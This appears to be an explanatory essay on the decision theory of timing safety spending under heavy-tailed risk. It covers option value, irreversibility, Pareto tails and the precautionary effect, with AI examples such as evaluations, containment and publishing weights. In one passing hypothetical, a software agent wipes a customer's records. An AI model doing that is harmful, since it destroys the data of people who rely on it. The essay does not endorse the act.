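# Timing of Safety and Reliability Investment under Uncertain, Heavy-Tailed AI Risk

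## What can be bought early, and what makes a loss heavy-tailed?

The timing of safety investment is a problem in decision theory and the economics of risk. Someone faces a loss that may never happen or may be ruinous, and can pay for protection now or wait until the danger is clearer. A town on a river has to choose when to raise its levee, a government when to stockpile vaccine, and an AI company when to pay for safety research, testing and safeguards. Early spending may go to the wrong remedy or to a danger that does not exist, but waiting may leave them unprotected when the loss occurs.

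The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by a large international group of experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. AI capabilities advance quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. Economists have studied the general form of this problem since the 1970s.

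### The problem in two periods

The simplest version that still contains the difficulty has two dates. At the first, the decision-maker makes a choice, $x_1$. Then a signal $s$ arrives, which might be a test result, a near miss or a new study. At the second date comes another choice, $x_2$, and only after that does the true state of the world, $\theta$, show itself and settle the payoff $v$. Courbage, Rey and Treich, in *Prevention and precaution*, their survey of the field, use a model of this form, in which the best plan solves

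$$\max_{x_1}\; E_s\Big[\max_{x_2 \in D(x_1)} E\big(v(x_1,x_2,\theta)\mid s\big)\Big].$$

We read the formula from the inside out. For each first choice $x_1$ and each possible signal, we find the best second choice in $D(x_1)$, the set of second choices that $x_1$ leaves open. We then average the results over all possible signals and pick the first choice with the highest average.

A small example can illustrate most of the terms that recur in this literature. A developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a flaw, which would cause a loss of 100 after release. A repair costs 30 and removes the flaw.

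The *expected loss* is the sum of every possible loss times its chance, here 0.2 × 100 = 20.

*Bayesian updating* revises the probability of each hypothesis according to how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 20%, and a test catches the flaw three times in four and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers that chance to 0.05/0.85, or about 6%.

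The *value of information* is how much learning something before a decision improves the expected outcome. Without a test, the developer releases the model as it is, because the repair costs 30 and the expected loss is 20. With a perfect test, the developer pays for the repair only in the 20% of cases where the flaw is present, at an average cost of 6, so the test is worth 14. The imperfect test in the last paragraph is worth 10.5. A test has value only if its result could change the developer's decision. If the repair cost 120, the developer would not buy it whatever the result, so either test would be worth nothing.

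The *hazard* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is 2% a month and we wait six months for better evidence, the chance that the catastrophe happens before the evidence arrives is about 11%. This chance is the *exposure while waiting*.

*Irreversible* describes a cost that nobody can recover or a harm that nobody can undo. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies. In the formula, an irreversible first choice shrinks $D(x_1)$.

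### Four things to buy

*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) gave economists the terms for three things that someone facing a loss can buy. They can also buy information.

Market insurance shifts a loss to an insurer in exchange for a premium, but it doesn't reduce the damage. For example, an AI company might buy a liability policy so that if its software agent wipes a customer's records and the customer sues, the insurer pays the damages.

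Self-insurance reduces the size of a loss. Despite the name, it involves no insurer. Courbage and colleagues give sprinklers and seat belts as examples. Containment is a form of self-insurance for AI. The developer runs a model in a closed computing environment with few permissions and no open network, which limits the damage the model can do if it misbehaves.

Self-protection lowers the chance of a loss. Locks and window bars, for example, make a burglary less likely but don't reduce the loss if a burglar gets in. Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, is a form of self-protection because success would make harmful behaviour rarer. Below, "protection" on its own covers both self-protection and self-insurance.

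An evaluation, meaning a set of tests for dangerous capabilities or tendencies, provides information but doesn't change the chance or size of a loss until someone acts on the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, roughly separates gathering information from reducing risk. It opens its chapter on risk assessment with system evaluations and covers the development of trustworthy, secure and reliable systems in a separate chapter.

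Real purchases often fit more than one of these categories. Good brakes make a crash both less likely and less violent, and a sealed environment may prevent some accidents as well as limit the rest. The distinctions still matter because buyers have reason to treat the purchases differently. Insurance or a sprinkler leaves a householder poorer if there is no fire but better off if there is one. A lock costs money either way, so a householder who buys one and is burgled anyway ends up poorer than if they had not bought it. This is why, in results that Courbage and colleagues review, a more risk-averse person always buys more self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, but not always more self-protection, which reduces its probability. The result for self-insurance no longer holds when the sprinkler may not work, because a cautious buyer then has to fear paying for it and losing the house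 as well, and the same problem applies to containment of uncertain strength.

Ehrlich and Becker also found that market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, so people install more sprinklers when insurance becomes more expensive. Market insurance and self-protection, however, can increase together. Timing creates a further difference between insurance and protection, because an insurer will not sell ordinary cover against a loss that everyone already knows is coming.

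### How a heavy tail differs from a thin one

So far the loss has been fixed at 100. In practice its size is also uncertain, and the shape of the distribution of possible losses can matter more than the average loss.

Some quantities, such as human height, cluster around a typical value. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the heights of the tallest and shortest men on record as 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. The populations of American towns and cities vary far more. By Newman's figures, they range from 52 people in the smallest town to 8 million in New York, a ratio of about 150,000. The average is therefore a useful estimate of a person's height but a poor estimate of a town's population.

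The normal distribution, or bell curve, describes quantities of the first sort. Under it, deviations from the mean quickly become less probable as they get larger. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how often a normally distributed daily loss would exceed its mean by a given number of standard deviations (sigma), the usual measure of spread. A loss at least three standard deviations above the mean should occur about once in 741 trading days, and a loss at least five above it about once in 13,900 years. The paper responds to a claim by Goldman Sachs's finance chief, who said in August 2007 that the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row.

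The standard model for quantities of the second sort is the Pareto distribution. It has a smallest value $m$, and above that the chance that a loss $L$ exceeds $x$ is

$$P(L > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

A loss is *heavy-tailed* (many economists say "fat-tailed") when the chance of exceeding $x$ falls as a power of $x$, at least for large $x$. The exponent $\alpha$ is the *tail index*. (Newman's exponents are higher by one because he measures the slope of the density rather than of the probability of exceeding $x$.) Doubling $x$ divides the chance of exceeding it by $2^{\alpha}$, whether $x$ is a thousand or a billion, so the formula has no cutoff above which losses become implausible.

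We can compare the two distributions by the chance that a loss exceeds ten times the median, the level that half of all losses exceed. Suppose the median is 100 and the normal distribution has a standard deviation of 90. This is generous, since the curve is then so wide that about 13% of its weight falls on losses below zero. A loss of 1,000 is still ten standard deviations above the median, and Dowd and colleagues give the chance of exceeding that level as about $7.6 \times 10^{-24}$. For the Pareto distribution, the median is $2^{1/\alpha}m$, so the chance of exceeding ten times the median is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-\alpha}$.

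| Distribution, with median 100 | Chance of a loss above 1,000 | Chance of a loss above 10,000 | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 90 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | below 10⁻²⁶⁰⁰ | 100 |
| Pareto, tail index 3 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 million | 119 |
| Pareto, tail index 2 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 | 141 |
| Pareto, tail index 1.5 | 1 in 63 | 1 in 2,000 | 189 |
| Pareto, tail index 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 | infinite |
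| Pareto, tail index 0.65 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 40 | infinite |

Normal and heavy-tailed distributions differ less nearer the mean. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of heavy tails in environmental economics, reports that a normal variable lands more than three standard deviations above its mean 0.13% of the time, while a Pareto variable with tail index 3 does so about 1.5% of the time. Someone with a short record of moderate losses could easily mistake one distribution for the other.

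A single extreme loss can be enough to show that losses are heavy-tailed, though. Two partners of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, called its losses a ten-sigma event. According to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), a power law of the same scale with tail index 2 produces such an event one time in 203. By Bayes' rule, even someone who had given the power law only one chance in a million beforehand should be almost certain of it afterwards. Dowd and colleagues dismiss heavy tails as an explanation in Goldman's case, arguing that a heavier tail might shift the decimal point in the probability by a hundred places and still leave the event impossible. This goes too far, because under the same power law a move of 25 units of scale has a chance of about 1 in 1,250. The power law could account for one such day, though several in a row would still need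 explaining.

The last column of the table needs more explanation. For a tail index above 1 the mean of a Pareto loss is

$$E(L) = \frac{\alpha m}{\alpha - 1},$$

which grows without limit as $\alpha$ comes down towards 1. To see why, cut the range of losses into bands, each twice as wide as the one before: $m$ to $2m$, $2m$ to $4m$, and so on. Every band contributes to the mean its losses times their chances. With a tail index of 2, each band contributes half as much as the one below it, and the sum settles down. At a tail index of 1 the losses double from band to band while their chances halve, so every band contributes the same amount, and there are infinitely many bands. Below 1, each band adds more than the last.

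A fair objection to infinite-mean models is that real losses are finite, because the world contains only so much money to lose. The average of any actual set of losses is finite too, but Newman answers that it is no guide to the next set, because it jumps whenever a much larger loss occurs. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, grant that financial losses have a ceiling and defend the models because they fit the data better in many cases. They add that imposing a bound can give varying or even misleading results. With a median loss of 100 and a tail index of 0.65, the mean is about 3,500 if no loss can exceed a million and about 40,000 if none can exceed a billion. The mean then depends almost entirely on the ceiling, which is usually unknown.

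An index of 0.65 is plausible. Chen and Wang collect published estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents and from nuclear power accidents, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses. Of these, cyber losses most resemble AI losses, but AI losses may not have the same index.

Heavy tails also make the past a poor guide to the worst that can happen. Pareto losses above a level $x$ average $\alpha x/(\alpha-1)$, where $\alpha$ is the tail index, so with an index of 2 the next record loss should on average be double the old record. Sprint records, by contrast, fall by hundredths of a second. Conte and Kelly describe both patterns in hurricanes. Record intensities differ by about 1%, while the second most damaging American hurricane since 1980 did 44% more damage than the third. The economist Martin Weitzman used tails like these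 to derive a theorem that casts doubt on ordinary cost-benefit analysis of catastrophes.

### Why the date is a separate question

A heavier tail can raise the expected loss, and with it the amount worth spending on protection, but this does not mean the money should be spent today. The usual calculation of how much to spend ignores timing. In it, a buyer who cares only about averages adds protection until one more unit of money reduces the expected loss by just one unit. Courbage and colleagues reserve the word "prevention" for this static problem and use "precaution" for choices made while knowledge is still growing.

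They illustrate the difference with an irreversible project, which can stand here for any irreversible purchase. The project brings a sure gain of 1 at once and later either gains or loses 3, with equal chances. Its expected value is 1, so it is worth doing. But someone who gives up the immediate gain, waits for the news and goes ahead only if it is good can expect 1.5, so waiting is better than acting at once. If there is a 40% chance that the opportunity disappears during the wait, waiting is worth only 0.9, and acting at once is better even though the project's payoffs are the same.

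## When is it better to wait for information?

In the irreversible project example, waiting was worth 1.5, compared with 1 for investing immediately, because the investor could drop the project if the news was bad. Arrow and Fisher made this argument about wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

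### The value of leaving a choice open

Suppose a tract of land can stay wild or be a building site in each of two periods, and building in the first period rules out wild land in the second. At the start of the second period everyone learns what each use is worth. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes $B_2(1,\theta)$ for the future benefit of developed land and $B_2(0,\theta)$ for the future benefit of wild land, with $\theta$ as before. For someone who leaves the land wild in the first period, the gain from choosing after the news rather than by the averages is

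$$E\big[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),B_2(1,\theta)\}\big]-\max\big\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\,E[B_2(1,\theta)]\big\}\;\ge\;0.$$

The first term averages the best choice in each state. The second takes the one choice that does best on average across all states, so it can never be larger than the first. For example, suppose developed land will be worth 6 for certain, while wild land will be worth 0 or 10 with equal chances. Developed land is worth more on average, 6 compared with 5. But someone who waits to learn the value of wild land can build if it is 0 and preserve if it is 10, which gives an average of 8. The difference between 8 and 6 is the *option value of waiting*, which environmental economists often call "quasi-option value". Even for someone with no aversion to risk, building at once makes sense only if it earns at least 2 more in the first period than wild land would.

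Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) spread a parallel argument among people who study business investment. In Fisher's restatement, a firm can build a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Suppose the factory costs 1,000, a widget sells for 100, the price will change permanently next year to either 150 or 50 with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. A factory built today is worth 1,100, for a profit of 100. A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price has risen has a 50% chance of making 650, which is worth about 295 today. The opportunity to build is like a call option, the right to buy a share at a set price, and keeping such an option can be more profitable than using it immediately, even when using it would already bring a profit.

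### A standing case: 10 now or 20 later

We can apply the same reasoning to protection, using a running example with round numbers. A company can buy protection for 10 now or 20 later, perhaps because a safeguard costs more to add to a finished system. There is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If it is, anyone without protection will lose 1,000 when it strikes, and there is a 5% chance that it strikes before the news arrives. We assume that the protection works completely, that the news settles whether the danger is real, and that the company cares only about average cost and ignores interest.

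Buying now costs 10. Never buying costs 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 on average. Waiting for the news, and buying only if the danger turns out to be real, costs

$$0.1\times(0.05\times 1{,}000+0.95\times 20)=6.9.$$

So the company should wait, even though the expected loss is ten times the price of protection. There is a 90% chance that the danger does not exist, in which case a company that waited pays nothing.

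On Dixit and Pindyck's measure, the option to postpone is worth 10 − 6.9 = 3.1 here. Arrow and Fisher's measure, which compares waiting with news to waiting without it, gives 24.9 − 6.9 = 18. The 24.9 is the average cost to a company that waits, learns nothing and then buys anyway (5 in losses during the wait and 19.9 for the protection). Fisher argues that the two measures are equivalent, but his proof cancels terms that are equal only if a company with no prospect of news would also wait, and in this case it would buy today. Hanemann (1989) had already found, in *Information and the concept of option value*, that Arrow and Fisher's option value is distinct from the value of information in the decision as a whole, though bounded by it. The value in the decision as a whole, 3.1, is the one that matters for timing.

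We can test the verdict in favour of waiting by changing one number at a time until the expected cost of waiting reaches 10. That cost is $p\,[hL+(1-h)K]$, where $p$ is the chance that the danger is real, $h$ is the chance that a real danger causes the loss while we wait, $L$ is the size of the loss, and $K$ is the price of acting later.

| Number changed | Standing case | Buy now if it is above |
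|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1,000 | about 1,620 |
| Exposure while waiting | 5% | about 8.2% |
| Later price | 20 | about 53 |
| Chance that the danger is real | 10% | about 14.5% |

The decision to wait is least sensitive to the later price of protection. That price would have to be more than five times today's before the company should hurry, so a warning that it will soon double is a weak argument for buying now. The decision is most sensitive to the chance that the danger is real, because a higher chance makes a loss during the wait more likely and makes protection bought now less likely to be wasted.

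The loss enters the formula only through $hL$. If nothing can happen before the news arrives, $h$ is zero and waiting costs 0.1 × 20 = 2, whether the loss would be a thousand or a billion. The loss only has to exceed the later price, so that the company buys protection once it knows the danger is real. In this case, the severity of the outcome, which people often cite when arguing for early action, is a reason to have protection in place by the time the danger can strike, but not a reason to buy it before the news arrives.

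Even a small chance of an early strike makes the size of the loss relevant to whether the company should wait. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the company should still buy now if the loss is above about 800,000. When the loss is heavy-tailed, there may be no chance of an early strike small enough to ignore.

### When the news may not come

The OECD lists an opportunity to learn as a third condition for this kind of option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. This condition is demanding in the standing case. Suppose the news might not arrive, and that without it the company has to buy blind for 20. Waiting costs 6.9 if the news comes and 24.9 if it does not, so the company should wait only if it is at least 83% sure of learning the answer, not just of knowing more next year.

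Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives over time whatever anyone does to the land. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) calls this "independent learning". In other cases, people learn by investing. *An Irreversible Investment Problem with a Learning-by-Doing Feature* (Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues, 2024) studies an investor who does not know whether a project is good or bad and learns faster the more they have invested. A wind farm operator, for example, learns more about output and repair costs as it builds more turbines. The investor cannot withdraw the money, so a large early stake is risky, but an investor with no stake sees only public information. Under some conditions, the best plan is to invest gradually, adding to the stake whenever confidence in the project reaches a new high.

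Spending on protection can also buy information, because a company that installs some monitoring will see attacks that other companies miss. In that case, the choice between 10 now and 20 later leaves out a third option, which is to buy a little now to find out whether to buy the rest.

In 2003 Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn applied the wait-and-see argument to companies' spending on information security. A company may first learn that a danger is real when someone breaks in. We can adapt the standing case by assuming that a real danger always starts with a smaller attack, which leaves time to buy protection for 20 before the loss of 1,000. If the first attack costs $a$, the expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × ($a$ + 20), which is less than the 10 it costs to buy protection now as long as $a$ is below 80. A company that spends heavily on security only after a break-in may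 therefore have been right to wait, even if it looks careless. The argument fails if the first successful attack could be ruinous.

### Money sunk and damage done

In the standing case, the company can't recover the 10 it loses if it buys now and the danger proves false, or the 1,000 it loses if it waits and the danger strikes. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, points out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both kinds of irreversibility, and that money sunk in a policy is a reason to wait, while lasting damage is a reason to act.

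His example is a policy that would end emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, at a sunk cost of $2 billion. Each ton already in the environment does $20 of harm a year. In ten years that figure will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal probability, and society can adopt the policy now or decide then. The policy's expected benefits are worth $2.5 billion today, so the usual calculation favours adopting it now.

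Pindyck then compares what society would lose and gain by acting early. Waiting delays the $2 billion expense and leaves a 50% chance of never having to spend it, and together these are worth $1.330 billion. Acting now prevents pollution that would do $1.243 billion of harm. Waiting is therefore better by $87 million, even though the policy's benefits exceed its costs by half a billion dollars in an ordinary cost-benefit test.

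These numbers are based on 2% of the pollution disappearing each year. If only 1% does, the benefit of acting early rises to $1.492 billion and society should adopt the policy now. Pindyck attributes the reversal to the greater irreversibility of the damage, but pollution that lasts longer also does more harm in total. This raises the policy's expected benefits from $2.5 billion to $3 billion, so the policy would look more urgent even if we ignored irreversibility.

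The other irreversibility is weaker if society can recover some of the money. In Pindyck's model, society should adopt the policy at once if it could cancel it after ten years and get back 90% of the cost. In the standing case, recovering just over a third of the 10 spent if the danger proves false is enough to make buying now cheaper than waiting. A company that buys computers for safety tests can use them for something else if the danger proves false, but it cannot recover a year of research on the wrong problem. The case for buying the computers early is therefore stronger than the case for starting the research early.

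In the paper, waiting also becomes more valuable when the range of possible harm widens around the same average, even though the worst case is worse. If the future harm per ton will be either $0 or $40, instead of $10 or $30, the average is still $20, but the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". With the average fixed, the value of waiting depends on how much society would regret the policy if the harm turned out to be low, and at $0 it would regret the whole expense.

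The same holds in the standing case. If we double the loss to 2,000 and halve the chance that the danger is real to 5%, the expected loss is still 100, but the cost of waiting falls from 6.9 to 5.95. A danger that is less likely but proportionally worse gives the company more reason to wait, because protection bought early is more likely to be wasted. If the loss grows and its probability does not fall, the expected loss rises and the company has more reason to act, as the table above shows.

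### Noise around a trend, and doubt about the trend

In these examples, the news arrives on a known date and settles the question, but in practice evidence often comes in gradually and never settles it. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) models this by letting the yearly harm per ton vary randomly over time. With no uncertainty, society should adopt the same $2 billion policy once the harm reaches $16 a ton. It should wait until the harm reaches $32 a ton if volatility is 20% a year, and about $60 if volatility is 40%.

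Balikcioglu, Fackler and Pindyck (2011), in *Solving optimal timing problems in environmental economics*, later reported that closed-form solutions in the published versions of Pindyck's two papers were wrong. The figures above come from his simplest case, where harm is proportional to the stock of pollution. Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, have since proved that the trigger in that case does not depend on how much pollution there already is. The value of waiting does depend on the level of pollution in other models, such as the one in *On the Role of Uncertainty in Timing Environmental Policies*, where pollution and its economic cost both fluctuate and are correlated.

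Pindyck's planner knows the trend in the harm per unit of pollution and is unsure only about the fluctuations around it. Basei and colleagues mainly study a planner who does not know the trend either. The harm may be rising at some rate or falling at the same rate, and the planner observes it over time and updates by Bayes' rule. The best policy is to act once the probability of a rising trend passes a threshold. This threshold rises over time, so the planner needs more confidence to act later.

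They then varied the two kinds of uncertainty numerically and found opposite effects. When the harm fluctuates more, the planner acts later on average, as in Pindyck's model. When the two possible trends are further apart, the planner acts earlier on average. Part of the reason is how quickly the planner can learn which trend is real. A short record is enough to distinguish a fast rise in harm from a fast fall, but the planner needs a much longer one if the two trends are close together or the fluctuations are large.

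The average date in this result covers only the cases in which the planner eventually acts. When the trends are further apart, the planner is more likely to act immediately, but also more likely never to act at all. The result therefore does not show that uncertainty about the trend always favors early action.

Widening the gap also raises the average harm, because steady growth adds more than steady decline takes away. If the two trends are equally likely, the expected harm per unit of pollution after 50 years is 13% above its present level at a rate of 1% a year, and 54% above at 2%. Part of the reason to act sooner is therefore the higher expected harm, not uncertainty alone. Pindyck's change from $10 and $30 to $0 and $40 kept the average the same, and in that case the extra uncertainty favoured waiting.

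## Does expecting to learn more call for more precaution now?

Pindyck, like Basei and colleagues, varied how uncertain the danger was. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, instead hold today's knowledge fixed and vary only how much people expect to learn later. They compare two economies that face the same risk, one where nobody will learn more about it and one where research will show more clearly how serious it is before the next decision. The *precautionary effect* holds if society should be more careful today when it expects the research.

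The question comes from environmental law. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Gollier and colleagues asked when ordinary decision theory supports such a rule.

Two of the examples above give opposite answers. In the standing case, the company should buy protection now if it will never learn more but wait if it expects to, so expecting to learn more cuts today's spending on protection from 10 to nothing. For the tract of land, suppose that building at once earns 1 more in the first period than leaving the land wild. Building is then better without news, by 7 to 6, but leaving the land wild is better with news, by 8 to 7. Here, expecting to learn more calls for more precaution now.

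In both examples, expecting to learn more favours the first choice that leaves more to decide later, which means delaying protection in one and leaving the land wild in the other. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved more generally that when one first choice fixes everything and the other keeps all options open, better information never makes the irreversible choice more attractive. This supports precaution only if the irreversible choice is the dangerous one.

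### Epstein's condition

Most choices are a matter of degree, such as how much to emit or how widely to release a product. To analyze these choices, Epstein needed to define better information. One signal is better than another if anyone facing any decision would do at least as well with it. Equivalently, the better signal spreads people's later beliefs more widely around their current ones. For example, a company that puts the chance of a danger at 10% might expect a weak test to move its estimate to 5% or 15%, and a perfect test to move it to 0% or 100%.

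Let $x_1$ be today's exposure to the danger, and let $\pi$ be the beliefs that people hold once the signal has arrived. The best they can then expect is

$$J(x_1,\pi)=\max_{x_2\in D(x_1)}E_\pi\big[v(x_1,x_2,\theta)\big].$$

Epstein's condition concerns the slope $\partial J/\partial x_1$, which is the effect of a little more exposure today on the best result achievable later. Better information lowers the best $x_1$ if this slope is concave in $\pi$ and raises it if the slope is convex, because better information spreads out beliefs, which lowers the average of a concave function and raises the average of a convex one. If the slope is neither concave nor convex, some improvements in information call for more exposure today and others for less.

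The condition has no general sign. $J$ itself is always convex in beliefs, which formally expresses the idea that free information cannot hurt a rational decision-maker. But the slope depends on the difference between $J$ at two nearby levels of exposure, and *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (De Lara, 2018) points out that the difference between two convex functions need not be convex. It can also be concave, or convex in some places and concave in others.

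Epstein's own examples go in both directions. A planner who can pave farmland but never restore it should pave less today if better information is coming. A manufacturer that does not yet know what its product will sell for can order equipment now or later at a higher price. It should order less now if it expects to learn more, which is the standing case with quantities in place of a yes-or-no choice. For a saver who is unsure what later investments will earn, better information has two opposing effects. It makes the money carried forward more productive, a reason to save more, but it also makes the saver better off later, a reason to save less.

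Expecting to learn more also differs from being less uncertain now. Both make a risk-averse person better off, but Epstein found no general relationship between their effects on the first decision.

### The value of later news at each level of exposure

De Lara and Gilotte (2010), in *Precautionary effect and variations of the value of information*, give a condition that is easier to interpret. Once someone has chosen today's exposure, we can ask how much the coming news is worth to them. If we call this $I(x_1)$, then

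$$V_{\text{news}}(x_1)=V_{\text{no news}}(x_1)+I(x_1).$$

Someone who expects news therefore maximises the same quantity as someone who does not, plus $I(x_1)$. If $I$ falls as exposure rises, the extra term favours less exposure, so the precautionary effect holds. If $I$ rises with exposure, the extra term favours more exposure.

The value of news rises with exposure in the standing case, where news is worth 18 to a company that has not bought protection and nothing to one that has. It falls with exposure for the tract of land, because news is worth 2 while the land is wild and nothing after building.

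In these all-or-nothing examples, the effect of expected learning on precaution has a clear direction because one of the choices leaves no later decision for the news to improve. When both choices leave something to decide, greater exposure may raise the value of some signals and lower the value of others. De Lara concludes that the precautionary effect holds for every signal only under a restricted class of preferences. In a later talk, *What Makes Information More Valuable?* (De Lara, 2025), he treats the problem as part of the wider question of when one decision-maker values information more than another.

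### When exposure builds up

Pollution that accumulates is harder to analyse, because today's emissions add directly to tomorrow's risk. Expecting to learn can then weaken the case for precaution, as a small example shows. Suppose that emitting $x$ in either of two periods brings a benefit of $12x-x^2/2$, and that total emissions do damage of $\theta(x_1+x_2)^2/2$ at the end. The severity $\theta$ is either 0 or 2, with equal chances.

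| | Emissions now | Later, if harmless | Later, if harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| News before the second period | 6 | 12 | 0 |

Society should emit 50% more in the first period if it expects news, because it can stop emitting completely if the pollution proves harmful. Each unit emitted early then adds to a smaller total in the case where pollution does damage. When first-period emissions are 4, one more unit adds about 8 to expected damage without news and about 5.3 with it. De Lara and Gilotte's condition also supports higher early emissions, since the value of news rises from 21.3 at emissions of 4 to 27 at emissions of 6.

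This result can hold even when pollution is irreversible. Suppose instead that $\theta$ is 6 with probability 1/6 and 0 otherwise, so the average is unchanged. If society could remove pollution, it should emit 9 now and remove 6 after bad news. If it can't, it should emit only 6 now. Being unable to remove pollution is a reason to emit less now, but 6 is still more than the 4 that society should emit when no news is coming.

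*Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) made this point about climate policy. Several economists had argued that the prospect of better information justified deeper cuts in emissions today, because nobody can undo warming. The paper showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem cannot settle the question. The example above shows how this can happen, because the slope of $J$ is convex in beliefs while society can still adjust its emissions freely, but has a concave kink at the point where society would like emissions below zero. Courbage and colleagues report that with quadratic benefits and damages, Ulph and Ulph found that better information could raise today's emissions. When Ulph and Ulph adapted an empirical model of warming, expected learning called for smaller cuts today at most parameter values.

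### Prudence and risk aversion

In the example, damage is subtracted separately from the benefits of emitting, so attitudes to risk play no part. Gollier and colleagues instead subtract damage from what people have left to consume. People choose how much of a possibly toxic good to consume in each period, $c_1$ and $c_2$, to solve

$$\max_{c_1}\;u(c_1)+E_s\Big[\max_{c_2}E\big(v(c_2-\theta(\delta c_1+c_2))\mid s\big)\Big].$$

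Here $\delta$ is the share of first-period consumption that is still toxic in the second period, and $\theta$ is the damage per unit of the accumulated total, $C=\delta c_1+c_2$. Second-period consumption, net of damage, equals $(1-\theta)C-\delta c_1$, so $C$ is like a stake in a risky investment and $\delta c_1$ is like a debt due in the second period. Consuming less today is therefore a way of saving, so the two forces on Epstein's saver also apply here.

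Better information lets people choose the stake more wisely, so they expect to consume more later and have less reason to hold back now. The strength of this wealth effect depends on absolute risk aversion, $A=-v''/v'$. But people will also respond more strongly to the news, consuming heavily if it is good and little if it is bad. Seen from today, this makes later consumption more variable, and prudent people save more when their future is riskier. The strength of this second force depends on absolute prudence, $P=-v'''/v''$. (Gollier and colleagues also use "precautionary effect" for this force alone.)

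The precautionary effect holds only if the second force is at least as strong as the first, which requires

$$P\ge 2A.$$

With constant relative risk aversion $\gamma$, someone with wealth $w$ has absolute risk aversion $A=\gamma/w$ and prudence $P=(\gamma+1)/w$. Prudence then exceeds twice risk aversion only if $\gamma$ is below 1. When $\gamma$ is exactly 1, which is logarithmic utility, prudence equals twice risk aversion and expecting to learn has no effect. Epstein had found the same threshold for his saver, who should save more when he expects better information only if his relative risk aversion is below 1.

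The inequality $P\ge 2A$ is always necessary for the result to hold generally, but it is not always sufficient, though people often quote it as if it were. It is sufficient if the risk is small, if $\theta$ has only two possible values, or if $v$ belongs to the HARA family, in which $1/A$ is a linear function of wealth. For any utility function outside that family, better information calls for less consumption today under some combinations of risk and signal, and for more under others. Outside that family, attitudes to risk alone therefore cannot justify the precautionary principle for every kind of danger.

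The condition that $\gamma$ is below 1 is also demanding, since anyone who meets it would accept an even chance of doubling or halving their wealth. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 100, and note that a value of about 30 would be needed to explain why shares have earned so much more than bonds. If the higher estimates are right, expecting to learn more is a reason for less precaution in this model, unless irreversibility outweighs it.

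They then added the constraint that second-period consumption cannot be negative, so people cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. The precautionary effect still holds under the conditions that guaranteed it without the constraint. In their numerical example, damage per unit is either 0.8 or 1.15, with equal chances, and a signal changes these chances to 70–30 or 30–70. With $\gamma=0.5$ and the constraint, the best consumption today is 10 without the signal and less than 2 with it. With logarithmic utility, the signal has no effect until it is strong enough for the constraint to bind, and then it lowers consumption today. With $\gamma=2$, irreversibility and risk attitudes have opposing effects, so making the signal more informative lowers consumption today at some levels of informativeness and raises it at others.

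The logarithmic case may explain why some climate economists, including William Nordhaus, found that learning made little difference to the best policy today. Economists used such findings to support modest cuts in emissions. Gollier and colleagues point out that many of the models behind these findings assumed logarithmic utility, which would remove most of the effect of learning if the models also lacked a binding irreversibility constraint. They leave testing this explanation to further research.

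### Equipment that nobody can return

Investment in protection can also be irreversible. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) studies a society that expects to learn more about a pollutant. The society may emit too much and be unable to remove the pollution, or it may build pollution controls that turn out to be unnecessary. When it expects to learn more, the first risk is a reason to emit less now, and the second is a reason to invest less in controls now. It can't do both if controls are the only way to cut emissions.

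In Kolstad's model, as Gollier and colleagues describe it, society must control at least as much of its emissions in the second period as in the first. If society later learns that the damage will be smaller than expected, it can't recover the cost of the early controls, so precaution is no longer the best policy. Pindyck's planner also weighs sunk costs against lasting damage, but Kolstad asks how that balance changes when people expect to learn more.

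### Which case fits an AI purchase?

Publishing a model's weights is the closest AI counterpart to building on wild land. Good evaluations are of little use to a developer that has already released the weights. If much better tests are due in six months, the developer has a reason to hold the weights back now, even if today's estimate of the danger would justify release.

Researching a fix for one suspected flaw is more like Kolstad's pollution controls or Epstein's equipment order. Expecting better tests is a reason to spend less on the fix today, as long as little can go wrong before the results arrive.

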